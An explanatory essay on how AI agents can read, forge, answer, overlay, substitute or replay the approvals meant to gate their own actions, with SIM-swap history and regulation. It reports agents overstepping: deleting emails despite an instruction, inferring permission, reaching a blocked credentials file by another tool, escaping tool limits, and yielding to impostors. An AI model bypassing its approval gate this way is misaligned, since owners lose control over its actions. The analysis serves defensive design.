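# Keeping AI agents from reaching the channels used to approve their own actions

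## How approval steps for AI agents work

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can take actions as well as write text. While a chatbot can describe the flights to Lisbon, an agent can also open the airline's website and book one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, defines agents as "identified and authorized software that uses language models to interact with external resources". Agents act through tools such as email, a browser, a phone or a command line.

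Agents make mistakes, and strangers can trick them, so many agents must get a person's approval before they do something serious. An approval gate is a check that blocks an action until a person approves it. The approval channel is everything the request and its answer pass through, including screens, inboxes, networks and devices. A gate is useful only if the agent can't supply the approval itself, and whether it can depends mostly on the channel.

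### What personal agents can get at

Personal agents work for one owner and use that owner's accounts. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse has its own cloud computer and browser and works across the apps its owner connects. The owner decides whether Muse may only read email or also send it. OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on agents, three weeks after Muse. They also have their own computers and work in the apps their owners connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that since December 2, a dot has also been able to log in to websites with its owner's saved passwords, once the owner agrees.

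OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. Its users, like those of Muse and Dots, tend to give their agents a lot of access. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) write in *I-HITL* that people frequently give personal agents broad access to email, payment methods, browser sessions and the command line.

Meta's Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, and OpenAI promises the same for dots that sign in through the password manager 1Password. This keeps the agent from leaking the password, but the agent still gets access to the account.

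Agents need approval for some actions because those actions are hard to undo. Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance for companies that build agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends sorting actions by risk. Under its baseline, an agent can read without approval, needs one reviewer for low-risk changes, and needs stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Muse follows roughly this pattern and checks with its owner before it sends an email or buys something.

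*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that an agent runs into new sub-tasks as it works, so owners can't decide in advance everything it may do. Asking them about every action doesn't work either. Meta's executives told the press that people who have to approve every small step start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Most designs therefore require approval only for a short list of actions.

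### One approval from start to finish

Three parties take part. There is the person. There is the platform, meaning the computer, phone or cloud machine on which the agent runs or which it controls. And there is the service, such as a bank, shop or wallet provider, that carries out the action. An approval then goes like this:

1. The agent, on the platform, requests an action, say a payment of $200.
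2. Software holds the action. If the gate belongs to the agent's own product, the platform does the holding. If it belongs to the bank, the service does.
3. Whichever party holds the action sends the person a request. It might be a question in the agent's chat window, a notification on a phone, or an email with a code in it.
4. The person reads the request and answers by tapping a button, typing the code or touching a sensor.
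5. The answer travels back to the platform or service that holds the action, which checks it and then either runs the action or drops it.

The AWS guidance describes a version for businesses. The workflow pauses and issues a token, a string that identifies this one pending decision. The token goes to an approval application through a message queue, a web address or a reviewer's mailbox. The reviewer decides in the application, which returns the token with a yes or a no. If nobody answers in time, the workflow usually blocks the action.

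Muse has a gate on the platform side, a second agent called the Sentinel. It runs on the same cloud machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval, and the Sentinel asks the owner when it needs to. Muse uses Stripe's payment service for purchases, and Stripe says the owner approves the total in the chat. Some shops then receive a single-use card number for that purchase.

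The person takes part in only one of the five steps, and the service usually has no direct connection to them. In the model that Breckenridge and colleagues use, everything the person sends to the service passes through the platform first. The service receives a code, or a signal that somebody tapped "approve", and has to infer that it came from the person.

### How many agents ask, and how

Runtime approval, in which a person approves or rejects individual operations as the agent works, is common in products but less common in research proposals. Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined as of April 2026. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions, and compared them with five commercial agents they tested in May and June 2026. Only three of the proposed systems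 put decisions to the user in real time, compared with four of the five commercial agents.

The gap between the proposals and what the companies do comes partly from different goals. Twelve of the 21 proposals are designed to reduce the user's effort, for instance by accepting rules in plain English or by predicting from the user's request what the agent should be allowed to do. The companies mostly ask the user for approval, and they ask often.

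The details vary a good deal from product to product:

| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that a permission covered; they found no way to approve in advance |
| Claude chatbot | Offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Asked for access to a folder, then kept that access for the life of the session |
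| Codex (desktop) | Asked by default; the user could switch on a second AI model to review actions instead |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Had no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail without asking |

Claude created an email draft without asking even though the "Needs approval" setting was on, and its own log marked the step as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's maker. An unsent draft is a minor action, but when a model infers permission, no person has approved anything, and the user in this case had no way of knowing that the question of approval had come up.

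A single approval can also cover many later actions. A dot that has permission to log in to a website stays logged in until the session expires or the owner clears the browser's cookies. AWS advises companies to tie any standing permission to a specific command or resource, and never to approve a whole type of operation without limits.

These counts are only a rough guide, because Michael and Roesner tested products from two companies, could not inspect the code, and finished their trials before Muse and Dots came out.

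### Codes, prompts and keys

An answer needs evidence that it came from the right person. Security engineers call each piece of evidence a factor, traditionally something the person knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that the number of factors matters less than their independence, meaning that an attacker who gets one should be no closer to getting the others. If someone types both a password and a one-time code into the same fake login page, the two protect against the page's owner no better than a single factor would.

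A one-time code is a short number that works once and expires quickly. When a service sends the code by text message or email, a correct answer shows that whoever typed it could read messages sent to that phone number or email address. An authenticator app doesn't need a message, because the app and the service have shared a secret since the user set up the app, and each computes the current code from that secret and the time.

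With a push prompt, the service sends a notification to a phone the user registered earlier, and the user taps to approve or deny. The user doesn't have to copy a code, but anyone who can trigger the prompts can keep sending them until the user gives in.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key is stored on the user's device or in a hardware accessory, and the service holds the matching public key. To check an approval, the service sends a new random challenge and the device signs it, normally after the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The signature works only for that service, and someone who records it can't use it to produce another. A security key is a small device that holds such keys and usually requires a touch before it signs.

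Passkeys are the strongest of these methods against a remote human thief, but Kodathala and colleagues note that neither a passkey on the agent's own machine nor an authenticator secret the agent can read is independent of the agent.

### Misled agents and agents with aims of their own

An agent that tries to get around its owner's approval is often following someone else's instructions. Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its owner's request and a stranger's email both as text, and can't reliably tell which to obey. The stranger only has to get the text in front of the agent, which doesn't require breaking into anything. Meta's advice to developers lists leaked private data and forced actions on the user's behalf among the possible results. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says that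 its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

An agent can also go wrong with no outsider involved. It may make a mistake, as when an OpenClaw agent, according to Axios, deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she gave it access to her email. A more worrying possibility is that the agent is misaligned and pursues an aim its owner doesn't share. This doesn't require malice, since an agent trying to finish its task may treat a restriction as an obstacle. Breckenridge and colleagues cite early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which repeatedly got around the limits on their tools and in some cases used resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

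Most research deals with agents that have been misled. Of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey, six have no stated threat model, and nearly all the rest address injection or plain error. None is designed for an agent that deliberately works against its owner. A filter that catches hostile emails does nothing about an agent with its own aim, but an approval step that the agent can't answer itself would stop both that agent and a misled one.

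### A wallet with a ten-dollar cap

Breckenridge and colleagues give an example from a real product. An owner has a personal agent that can read the owner's email, and asks it to do a routine task, such as summarizing the day's messages. The agent also holds a cryptocurrency wallet for small purchases. The wallet's provider enforces a daily cap of $10. To raise the cap, someone has to enter a one-time code, which the provider emails to the owner.

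In theory, this is a sensible gate. The provider enforces the cap on its own servers, so the agent can't just edit the number. A misled or misbehaving agent can therefore lose its owner at most $70 in a week, rather than everything in the wallet.

The provider presumably expected the owner to be the one asking for a higher cap. The provider holds the change and sends a code to the owner's inbox, and the cap goes up once the owner enters the code. Entering the code proves that whoever did so could read the inbox, which was effectively proof that it was the owner when the provider designed this step.

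Then the owner connected the inbox to the agent. Nothing changed on the provider's side, but both the owner and the agent can now read the inbox, and the provider can't tell which of them entered a correct code. Risk tiers like those from AWS don't obviously help, because they let an agent read without asking, and the agent can get the code just by reading the inbox.

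## What it means for an agent to reach its approval channel

An agent reaches an approval channel if it can read, forge, answer or alter what passes through that channel. Reading the owner's inbox is only one way to get around an approval gate. Kodathala and colleagues give a more exact definition, which starts from everything the agent controls and lists six ways that control can undermine an approval.

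### What the agent controls

Under this definition, an agent's reach includes its memory, the text it is working from, and every tool it can use, along with the results. It also includes every place the agent can read or write (including its chat with the owner), the machine it runs on, and any password or key on that machine.

Assuming that an agent can reach everything on its machine is pessimistic, because most agents don't control the computers they run on. Breckenridge and colleagues make this assumption and acknowledge that it is strong, since their own attacks worked without taking over the machine. They defend it by noting that agents have already escaped from sandboxes, the walled-off environments meant to contain them, and that language models can find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. An agent may also be able to reach more than the tools its owner has granted, such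 as a calendar, would suggest. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview used a tool meant only for editing files to gain the ability to run any code on the machine.

### Six ways an approval can fail

Kodathala and colleagues imagine a hostile agent that uses everything it can reach, and they list six things that can go wrong with the request, the answer or the check on the answer.

| The approval is | if the agent can | Example |
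|---|---|---|
| Readable | see a valid answer or reconstruct one | A bank emails a code to an inbox the agent can read |
| Forgeable | compute a valid answer without the person | The key that signs approvals is in a file on the agent's computer |
| Answerable | reply through the channel the person would use | The "approve" button is on a screen the agent can click |
| Overlayable | change how the request looks without changing the action | The owner sees "electricity bill" above a payment to a stranger |
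| Substitutable | use the approval of one action to run another | The owner approves $20 for a florist, and $2,000 goes elsewhere |
| Replayable | use one approval twice, or in another session | The owner approves one gift card, and the agent buys two |

An agent always has some influence on the approval request, because it chooses which action to ask for and the request should change when the action does. Overlaying is the failure in which the agent can change the description without changing the action. Kodathala and colleagues make an exception for a box that the software clearly labels as the agent's own, untrusted explanation.

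Substitution and replay can happen even if the agent can't read or answer anything in the channel. The person did approve something, but the approval didn't specify which action it covered or how many times it could be used. Keeping an agent out of the channel is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

Any one of the six disqualifies an approval. Kodathala and colleagues count an approval as independent of the agent only if an agent using its full reach has a negligible chance of running any action that an honest person didn't approve, either individually or through a standing permission with limits. They use "negligible" in the cryptographic sense, meaning a chance about as small as that of guessing a long key. They call any other approval "single-factor with respect to the agent", however many codes and passwords it involves.

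Breckenridge and colleagues have a similar criterion, approval-binding, under which no adversary can get the service to accept an approval that the person never gave. They also require the service to accept an honest person's approval. Without that requirement, a service that rejected every approval would pass the test.

An independent approval can still be a bad one, because a person can read an accurate description of a harmful action and approve it anyway.

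### Is a reachable approval evidence of anything?

The case against reachable channels can be put as a short argument:

1. An approval is evidence that the person agreed only if it would be missing had the person not agreed.
2. An agent that reaches the channel can produce the approval without the person.
3. So an approval that comes through a channel the agent reaches is no evidence that the person agreed.

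The first premise is too strict as stated, because evidence comes in degrees. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which its owner would accept 900 and refuse 100. If the agent never answers for its owner, the service receives 900 approvals, all genuine. If the agent forges an approval in one of every ten cases where the owner would refuse, the service receives 910, of which only about 1% are false, so an approval is still good evidence that the owner agreed. If the agent forges an approval in every such case, the service receives 1,000, and an approval is no longer evidence that the owner agreed.

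The service can't tell from the approvals themselves how often an agent forges them. That rate matters, and showing that the agent can forge approvals doesn't establish it. The service therefore has to trust the agent, which the owner set up the approval gate to avoid. Forged approvals are also concentrated among the requests the owner would have refused, since an agent has no reason to forge an approval the owner would have given anyway.

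Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of reach. An agent that can read a one-time code can use it to approve its own action, but an agent that reads a passkey's signature gains nothing, because the next request needs a new signature. An agent that sees a notification on its owner's phone can't necessarily tap it, and an agent that can only change the wording of a request still needs the person to answer.

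Both premises can be repaired. The second should be that the agent can obtain an approval for an action the person hasn't agreed to, whether by making a misleading request or by using a stolen code. The conclusion should be that an approval from a channel the agent can reach adds nothing to the trust already placed in the agent. That is weaker than "no evidence", but still a serious problem for a safeguard against agents that misbehave.

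### Hard cases

**A "yes" in the agent's own chat.** In the simplest design, the agent asks for approval and looks for the answer in a chat where it can also write, so the approval is both overlayable and answerable. Other people may be able to answer too. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents that had email, chat, files and a command line. One agent asked twice for confirmation before it reset its email account. Kodathala and colleagues point out that both confirmations came from the non-owner who had requested the reset.

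Meta's Muse is harder to classify. It also talks to its owner in a chat, but a separate Meta agent, the Sentinel, asks for the approval. Muse can't supply the answer if the separation between the two agents holds. On the strictest reading, the approval still isn't independent, because the Sentinel runs on Muse's machine. Kodathala and colleagues consider a similar design, in which trusted software on the agent's machine displays the request, and they count it as failing only if the agent takes over that machine. That seems a fairer way to judge Muse.

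An agent that can read an authenticator secret stored on its machine can compute the same codes as its owner's app. In one respect this is worse than having codes sent by email, because an email gives the owner a chance to notice that somebody has asked for a code, while an authenticator produces codes without sending any message.

**A passkey on that machine.** The agent usually can't copy the private key, but it may not need to if it can get the device to sign. If a PIN typed on the agent's machine unlocks the key, an agent that has the PIN can type it. A fingerprint is better if agents can't physically touch anything, as Breckenridge and colleagues assume. But passkey devices sign a challenge without displaying what it is for. The explanation appears on the agent's screen, so the owner could be shown one payment and approve another. The passkey therefore isn't independent of the agent,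 but requiring a fingerprint still stops the agent from approving anything while its owner is asleep.

Companies often want two people to approve a large payment. If both people use the same login, an agent that gets into it can approve the payment twice, and the service will record two approvals even though no person has seen the request. The second approval adds security only if the agent would have to reach something beyond that login to get it.

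A case from *Agents of Chaos* shows how easily this goes unnoticed. Two agents received an email alleging that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the story, which a researcher had made up. They then checked with their owner through one of the allegedly stolen accounts, and each took the other's agreement as further support. An impostor would have given them the same reassurance.

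**An agent that could reach the channel but never has.** One of the agents, Jarvis, shared storage with its email server, so it could alter stored emails directly. A researcher who wasn't its owner urged it to do so several times, and it refused each time. Under the definition, those emails are still within Jarvis's reach, because reach depends on what an agent could do.

A clean record shows only how the agent responded to the pressure it met, though that may be all an owner needs for a $10 purchase. The same researcher had already got Jarvis to hand over emails containing sensitive information. Shapira and colleagues also report that several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one attempt worked. These are single cases from an exploratory study, so they don't show how often agents give way, but one case is enough to show that earlier refusals don't guarantee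 later ones.

### Rules and barriers

An owner can give an agent a rule to ask first, or set up a barrier that blocks the action until the owner approves it. Unlike the rule, the barrier works even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" according to Fortune (2026), asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it and kill its processes. Axios describes lost files on her Mac, but Yue's own posts are about emails.

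Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her instruction. She had tried the same task for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces earlier material with a summary when a long session fills the space a model has for text. She said the summary left out her instruction. She had also deleted instructions to be proactive from the agent's configuration files beforehand, but she wasn't sure she had found them all.

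Later experiments make her explanation plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that obeyed a similar instruction until compaction removed it. When the user then asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. The same paper introduced a set of tests called ConPACT. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints on those tests.

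The losses are smaller in some settings. In long programming tasks, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and about two in three after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Approval rules such as "Ask me before you delete anything" are instructions about how to work, so they are among the most likely to disappear. An outsider can make this more likely by influencing the summary so that it leaves out a legitimate rule, an attack described in *Governance Decay* (2026).

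Developers can reduce these losses by storing constraints separately from the summary, which preserved most of the constraints on the ConPACT tests. This is worth doing, but it only helps the agent remember the rule. Yue's agent apologized and said it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get explicit approval in future. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw agents can edit their own memory and instruction files, so this rule was as much within the agent's reach as the first one.

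The agent was able to delete email without forging Yue's approval or intercepting anything, because nothing held the deletions while she decided. Her instruction looked like an approval gate as long as the agent obeyed it. A barrier could have been as simple as a connection that let the agent read email but not delete it.

Identity checks can be rules as well. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash noticed the deception and refused to cooperate, but accepted the same impostor in a new conversation, where it couldn't see the earlier one. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and handed over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving agents their owner's permanent account number, which would help on that chat platform but not necessarily elsewhere. As long as the agent itself decides who its owner is, anyone who can convince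 it that they are the owner can approve its actions.

A barrier also has to cover every route to the thing it protects. Breckenridge and colleagues tested coding agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a setting that denied them access to a file of credentials. They ran ten models 50 times each, with hidden instructions in the material the agents worked on. The setting blocked the route it applied to, but seven of the models reached the file through another tool in at least one run.

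### Older versions of the idea

Computer scientists were working on these problems long before there were AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly. Reach is broader because it includes what an agent could access indirectly. The paper also describes something like an approval gate, called a "prescript", which is a rule that someone has to follow before getting access and which leaves room for human judgment.

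Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object and to reliably identify where each request comes from. The Claude Code setting didn't meet the first requirement, since it checked one route and left another open. The wallet's provider checks every change to the cap, but it doesn't meet the second requirement because it can't tell whether the owner or the agent entered the code. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, as a website does when it keeps one of OpenAI's dots logged in after a single approval.

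A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, provided that different people or programs hold the keys. Banks use two-key locks on safe-deposit boxes. Businesses apply the same principle, called separation of duties, so that an employee who requests a payment can't also approve it. An agent that requests a higher cap and reads the code from the inbox holds both keys, so it can approve its own request.

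The closest match to the wallet is an incident from the 1970s that Hardy recalls in *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the file, and the billing information was lost.

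Hardy argued that the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to keep them apart. Similarly, an agent that reads email has its owner's authority over the inbox, and a stranger's message can lead it to use that authority for the stranger's purposes. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler permission to write in the system folder. The wallet provider's emailed code became unsafe in the same way when the owner connected the inbox to the agent.

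Tymshare's first fix was to let the compiler specify which authority it was using for each file. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that identify a particular file and grant access to it. The compiler would use its own token for statistics and the user's token for the user's output. Either fix works for a program that is trying to do its job and only needs to keep its authorities separate. An agent with an aim of its own isn't confused about whose authority it has, and would use whichever authority got it the code.

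## Codes sent to a phone number, and SIM swaps

The wallet provider could text its code to the owner's phone instead of emailing it. This may well be an improvement, since the agent in that example reads the inbox but can't see the phone. However, thieves have been getting hold of texted codes for years, and their methods show that a correct code is weak evidence that the owner approved the action.

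### What a texted code proves

When a service texts a code to a phone number, the customer's phone company, or carrier, looks up which SIM card currently has that number. (A SIM card is the chip that identifies a subscriber to the network.) The network delivers the message to the phone that holds the card, and somebody reads the code and types it into the service's website. The service can observe only that it sent the code and that somebody entered it.

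A correct code shows only that someone controlled the phone number when the message arrived. That person may not be the owner.

Carriers can reassign phone numbers. In a SIM swap, a fraudster gets the carrier to transfer a victim's number to a SIM card that the fraudster holds, so the victim loses the number while still having the phone. Numbers also change hands without fraud, because carriers give abandoned numbers to new customers. If the previous customer forgot to update an account, its codes go to the new customer. The computer scientist Kevin Lee studied these risks in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States* (2021).

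Codes can also leak without a SIM swap. Phone networks largely trust one another, and outsiders have sometimes exploited that trust to intercept texts. Malware on a phone can read texts as they arrive. Many people also have their texts copied to a laptop or tablet, where anyone using the device can read a code without having the phone.

In those cases the intruder never controls the number, so even "control of a phone number" is a slight overstatement. The person who types the code may not have seen the message either, because a caller claiming to be from the bank may have persuaded the owner to read it aloud.

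### How carriers checked their callers

A SIM swap works only if the carrier approves it, so the security of a texted code depends on how well the carrier checks who is asking. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested those checks at five US carriers. They opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier, according to PhoneArena, and then asked the carriers to move the numbers to new SIM cards. The trials ran from May through July 2019, according to Fierce Wireless (*Researchers identify 5 prepaid carriers as vulnerable to SIM swap fraud*).

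All five carriers used identity checks that an impostor could easily beat. The stronger checks added little security because a caller could generally bypass them by passing the weakest one. PhoneArena reported that the researchers succeeded ten times out of ten at Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T.

The study's four-in-five success rate for SIM swaps is a fair description of how the carriers did on this test, but it isn't an estimate of how often real criminals succeed. The researchers tried to move numbers on prepaid accounts they had opened themselves, over a single summer. They also looked briefly at ordinary monthly accounts at three carriers and found, very tentatively, that some carriers might check those customers more carefully. Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, overstated this result when she said the study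 had found that four out of five SIM-swap attempts in the United States succeed, a remark Lee and colleagues quote on their website.

In the same study, Lee and colleagues worked out the login policies of more than 140 websites that authenticate people by phone. On 17 of them, a thief could take over an account with a SIM swap alone, without the password. Nine of the 17 companies left the problem unfixed after the researchers tried to report it.

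T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using customers' call records to identify them. It later reported that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by over 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* (2026). The company credits its identity checks and the locks that stop a number from moving to another SIM card or carrier. If that's right, the weaknesses of 2019 depended largely on how much effort a carrier was willing to make.

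### How many people report it

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives three years of figures for SIM swaps, from which the average losses follow:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | $26,500 |
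| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | $17,900 |

SIM swaps made up only about 0.1% of the complaints in 2025 and less than 0.1% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover that year, with losses of $360 million, and it refers readers of that figure to a warning about criminals who pose as bank support staff. Criminals seem to deceive customers far more often, and for far more money, than they deceive phone carriers.

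The true number of SIM swaps is surely higher. Many victims never complain to the FBI, and a stolen number is usually the first step in another crime, which the victim may report instead. The fall in losses is also less reliable than it looks, because with about a thousand complaints a year, a few very large thefts can change the total.

T-Mobile's 99% fall is hard to reconcile with a 10% fall in complaints to the FBI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because T-Mobile counts from 2022, a year before the FBI's table starts, and other carriers may have improved less. Still, the FBI's count is no evidence that SIM swaps have nearly disappeared nationwide.

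### The takeover of the SEC's account

On January 9, 2024, a post on the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) falsely announced that the agency had approved funds holding bitcoin. According to the SEC (2024), an intruder had gained control, through the carrier, of the phone number linked to the account and used it to reset the account's password. The SEC found no evidence that the intruder had entered the agency's systems.

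The agency issued a correction within 15 minutes. Bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. Eric Council Jr., a 26-year-old from Alabama, pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft. In May a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, about as much as he admitted receiving for SIM swaps. He also admitted attempting more SIM swaps in June 2024, five months after the false post.

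Multi-factor authentication was off on the SEC's X account at the time. X had disabled it in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble getting into the account, and the staff didn't turn it back on until after the takeover. Whether it would have stopped the intruder depends on the kind of second factor. Codes from an authenticator app probably would have, because the app doesn't use the phone number, but texted codes would have gone to the intruder, who controlled that number.

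In March 2023, X stopped offering texted login codes to users who didn't pay for its Premium plan, citing SIM swaps as a reason, according to SC Magazine. Ten months later, someone who controlled the SEC's phone number could still reset the password to its X account. Removing texts from the login does little good if password resets still rely on them.

### What regulators ask of carriers and services

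The FCC (2023) adopted rules against SIM swaps in November 2023. Carriers must authenticate customers securely before moving a number to a new device or another carrier, and must notify customers immediately when someone requests a move. The order cites Lee and colleagues more than 50 times.

The FCC adopted the rules in 2023, but carriers didn't have to comply right away. The FCC delayed several of the main provisions indefinitely at the outset because they required carriers to collect information, which meant the White House's Office of Management and Budget had to review them. Industry groups then asked for a delay to the rest. On July 5, 2024, three days before carriers had to start complying, the FCC waived the deadline for every rule in the order, as tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) explains. The waiver lasts until the review is complete and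 the FCC announces a new date. A service that relies on texted codes therefore can't assume from the 2023 order that carriers are following the rules.

The other set of requirements applies to the services that send the codes. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's authentication standard, SP 800-63B-4 (NIST (2025)), which binds federal agencies and influences many private companies. Its chapter on methods, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, treats a texted code as a form of out-of-band authentication, meaning the code travels by a separate route from the login or request it is meant to confirm.

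NIST restricts sending codes over the phone network but doesn't forbid it. A service that texts codes must offer alternatives to everyone. Before sending a code, it should check for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or a move to another carrier. It must treat a customer's request to register a different number as adding a new means of authentication, with all the checks that involves.

NIST is stricter about email, which it bans for out-of-band authentication. Services may still email a code to confirm an address or to help someone recover an account. The recovery exemption is a large one. Password resets gave access to the SEC's account, and they would probably give an agent that can read its owner's inbox access to many others.

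The standard also requires codes to have at least six digits, work only once, and expire within ten minutes. NIST recommends that a locked phone indicate that a code has arrived without displaying it. NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask people only to compare two numbers and tap "approve", because people approve them without comparing the numbers.

These are sensible limits against guessing. A random guess at a six-digit code is right one time in a million, and the service must limit how many guesses it allows. The limits don't stop someone who can read the message, because ten minutes is enough time to read the code and enter it.

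### Doing without the phone number

Some services let users turn off texted codes. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes one such option, added for ChatGPT accounts in April 2026. Users who turn it on must log in with passkeys or physical security keys. The setting disables passwords, as well as codes sent by text or email. It also disables account recovery by email or by text, which is the method the SEC's intruder used.

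OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security* says that, in place of the old recovery methods, users must register at least two secure ways to log in and save a set of single-use recovery keys. When someone enters a valid recovery key, OpenAI waits 48 hours before unlocking the account. The wait is a nuisance for an owner who has lost a phone, but it also stops a thief with a stolen key from getting in immediately.

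However, a user who loses every way of signing in to or recovering the account may lose it for good, since OpenAI's support staff can't restore access. That's presumably why the setting is optional for most people. Since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has required it for individuals who use its most permissive cybersecurity models, while organizations can instead show that they have comparable protection.

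If a user turns the setting off, passwords and texted codes come back, so the setting protects an account only if an attacker can't disable it. OpenAI may ask for a secure login first, which should stop a thief who has only the phone number. An agent already working in its owner's logged-in browser might get further, depending on whether OpenAI asks for that login and whether the agent can complete it.

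The setting also covers only the OpenAI account. Each bank or shop where a dot acts for its owner decides whether to keep texting codes.

### Agents with access to texts or calls

SIM swappers have to deceive a carrier to get a victim's texts. An agent may have them because its owner wanted help.

In the simplest case, the owner's texts also appear on the Mac where an OpenClaw agent runs. The codes are then on the agent's machine, which puts them within its reach as Kodathala and colleagues define it. The owner may not think of this as giving the agent access to a phone, because they set up message syncing years ago for their own convenience.

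NIST's standard, written for ordinary logins, has a rule that fits this case well. A second channel can count as out of band even if it ends on the same device as the first, as long as the device doesn't leak information between the two without the person taking part. An agent that reads the code from the messages app and types it into the browser creates such a leak. The text arrives separately through the phone network, but both channels end on the agent's computer. An agent that could operate the phone's screen would also create such a leak.

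Agents that run in the cloud usually have less access to their owner's texts. *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (roughly, "Verification codes can't stop personal agents any more"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a dot can use login codes that arrive in a connected inbox but may still need its owner to deal with texted ones. A texted code is therefore a better barrier against that agent than an emailed one, even though a SIM swapper might prefer the text.

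Relying on this to last would be unwise. According to the article, a user complained in late September that a dot had stalled at an emailed code despite having permission to read the inbox. On November 8, a member of OpenAI's product team announced that dots could now use such codes, with the owner's permission either once or every time. Texted codes interrupt an agent's work in the same way, so the companies are under the same pressure to remove that interruption, and a service can't tell from its side when they do.

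An agent could also have its own phone number, much as Elon Musk's Grok Bot can have its own email address. This causes no trouble if everyone understands that the number belongs to the agent. A code sent there shows that the agent received it, which is fine for an account the agent opened to do its job. But if the owner gives a service that number for the owner's security codes, perhaps to avoid having to answer the phone, the service will send its requests for the owner's approval straight to the agent.

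Grok Bot can make phone calls too. According to 凤凰网, it can call a person or a business, make a request, note the reply and send its owner a summary. An owner might reasonably ask an agent to call their carrier and sort out a phone plan. The carrier then has to decide whether the caller speaks for the customer and for which purposes. The checks that failed in 2019 didn't stop strangers, and an agent that has read years of its owner's email may know far more about the customer than a stranger would. A lock on the number helps, as long as the agent can't log in to the carrier's website and remove it.

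Most of the protections against SIM swaps don't carry over to an agent that already has access to the messages:

| Protection | Against an outsider who steals the number | Against an agent that can read the texts |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier checks identity before it moves a number | Can prevent the theft | No effect, because the number doesn't move |
| The carrier notifies the customer of a SIM change | Gives the victim a warning | No effect, because the SIM card is the same |
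| The service looks for a recent SIM change | Can hold back the code | Finds nothing unusual |
| The service uses an authenticator app instead of texts | Makes the stolen number useless for codes | Works only if the agent can't read the app's secret |
| The owner keeps texts off the agent's computer | No effect | Closes this route |

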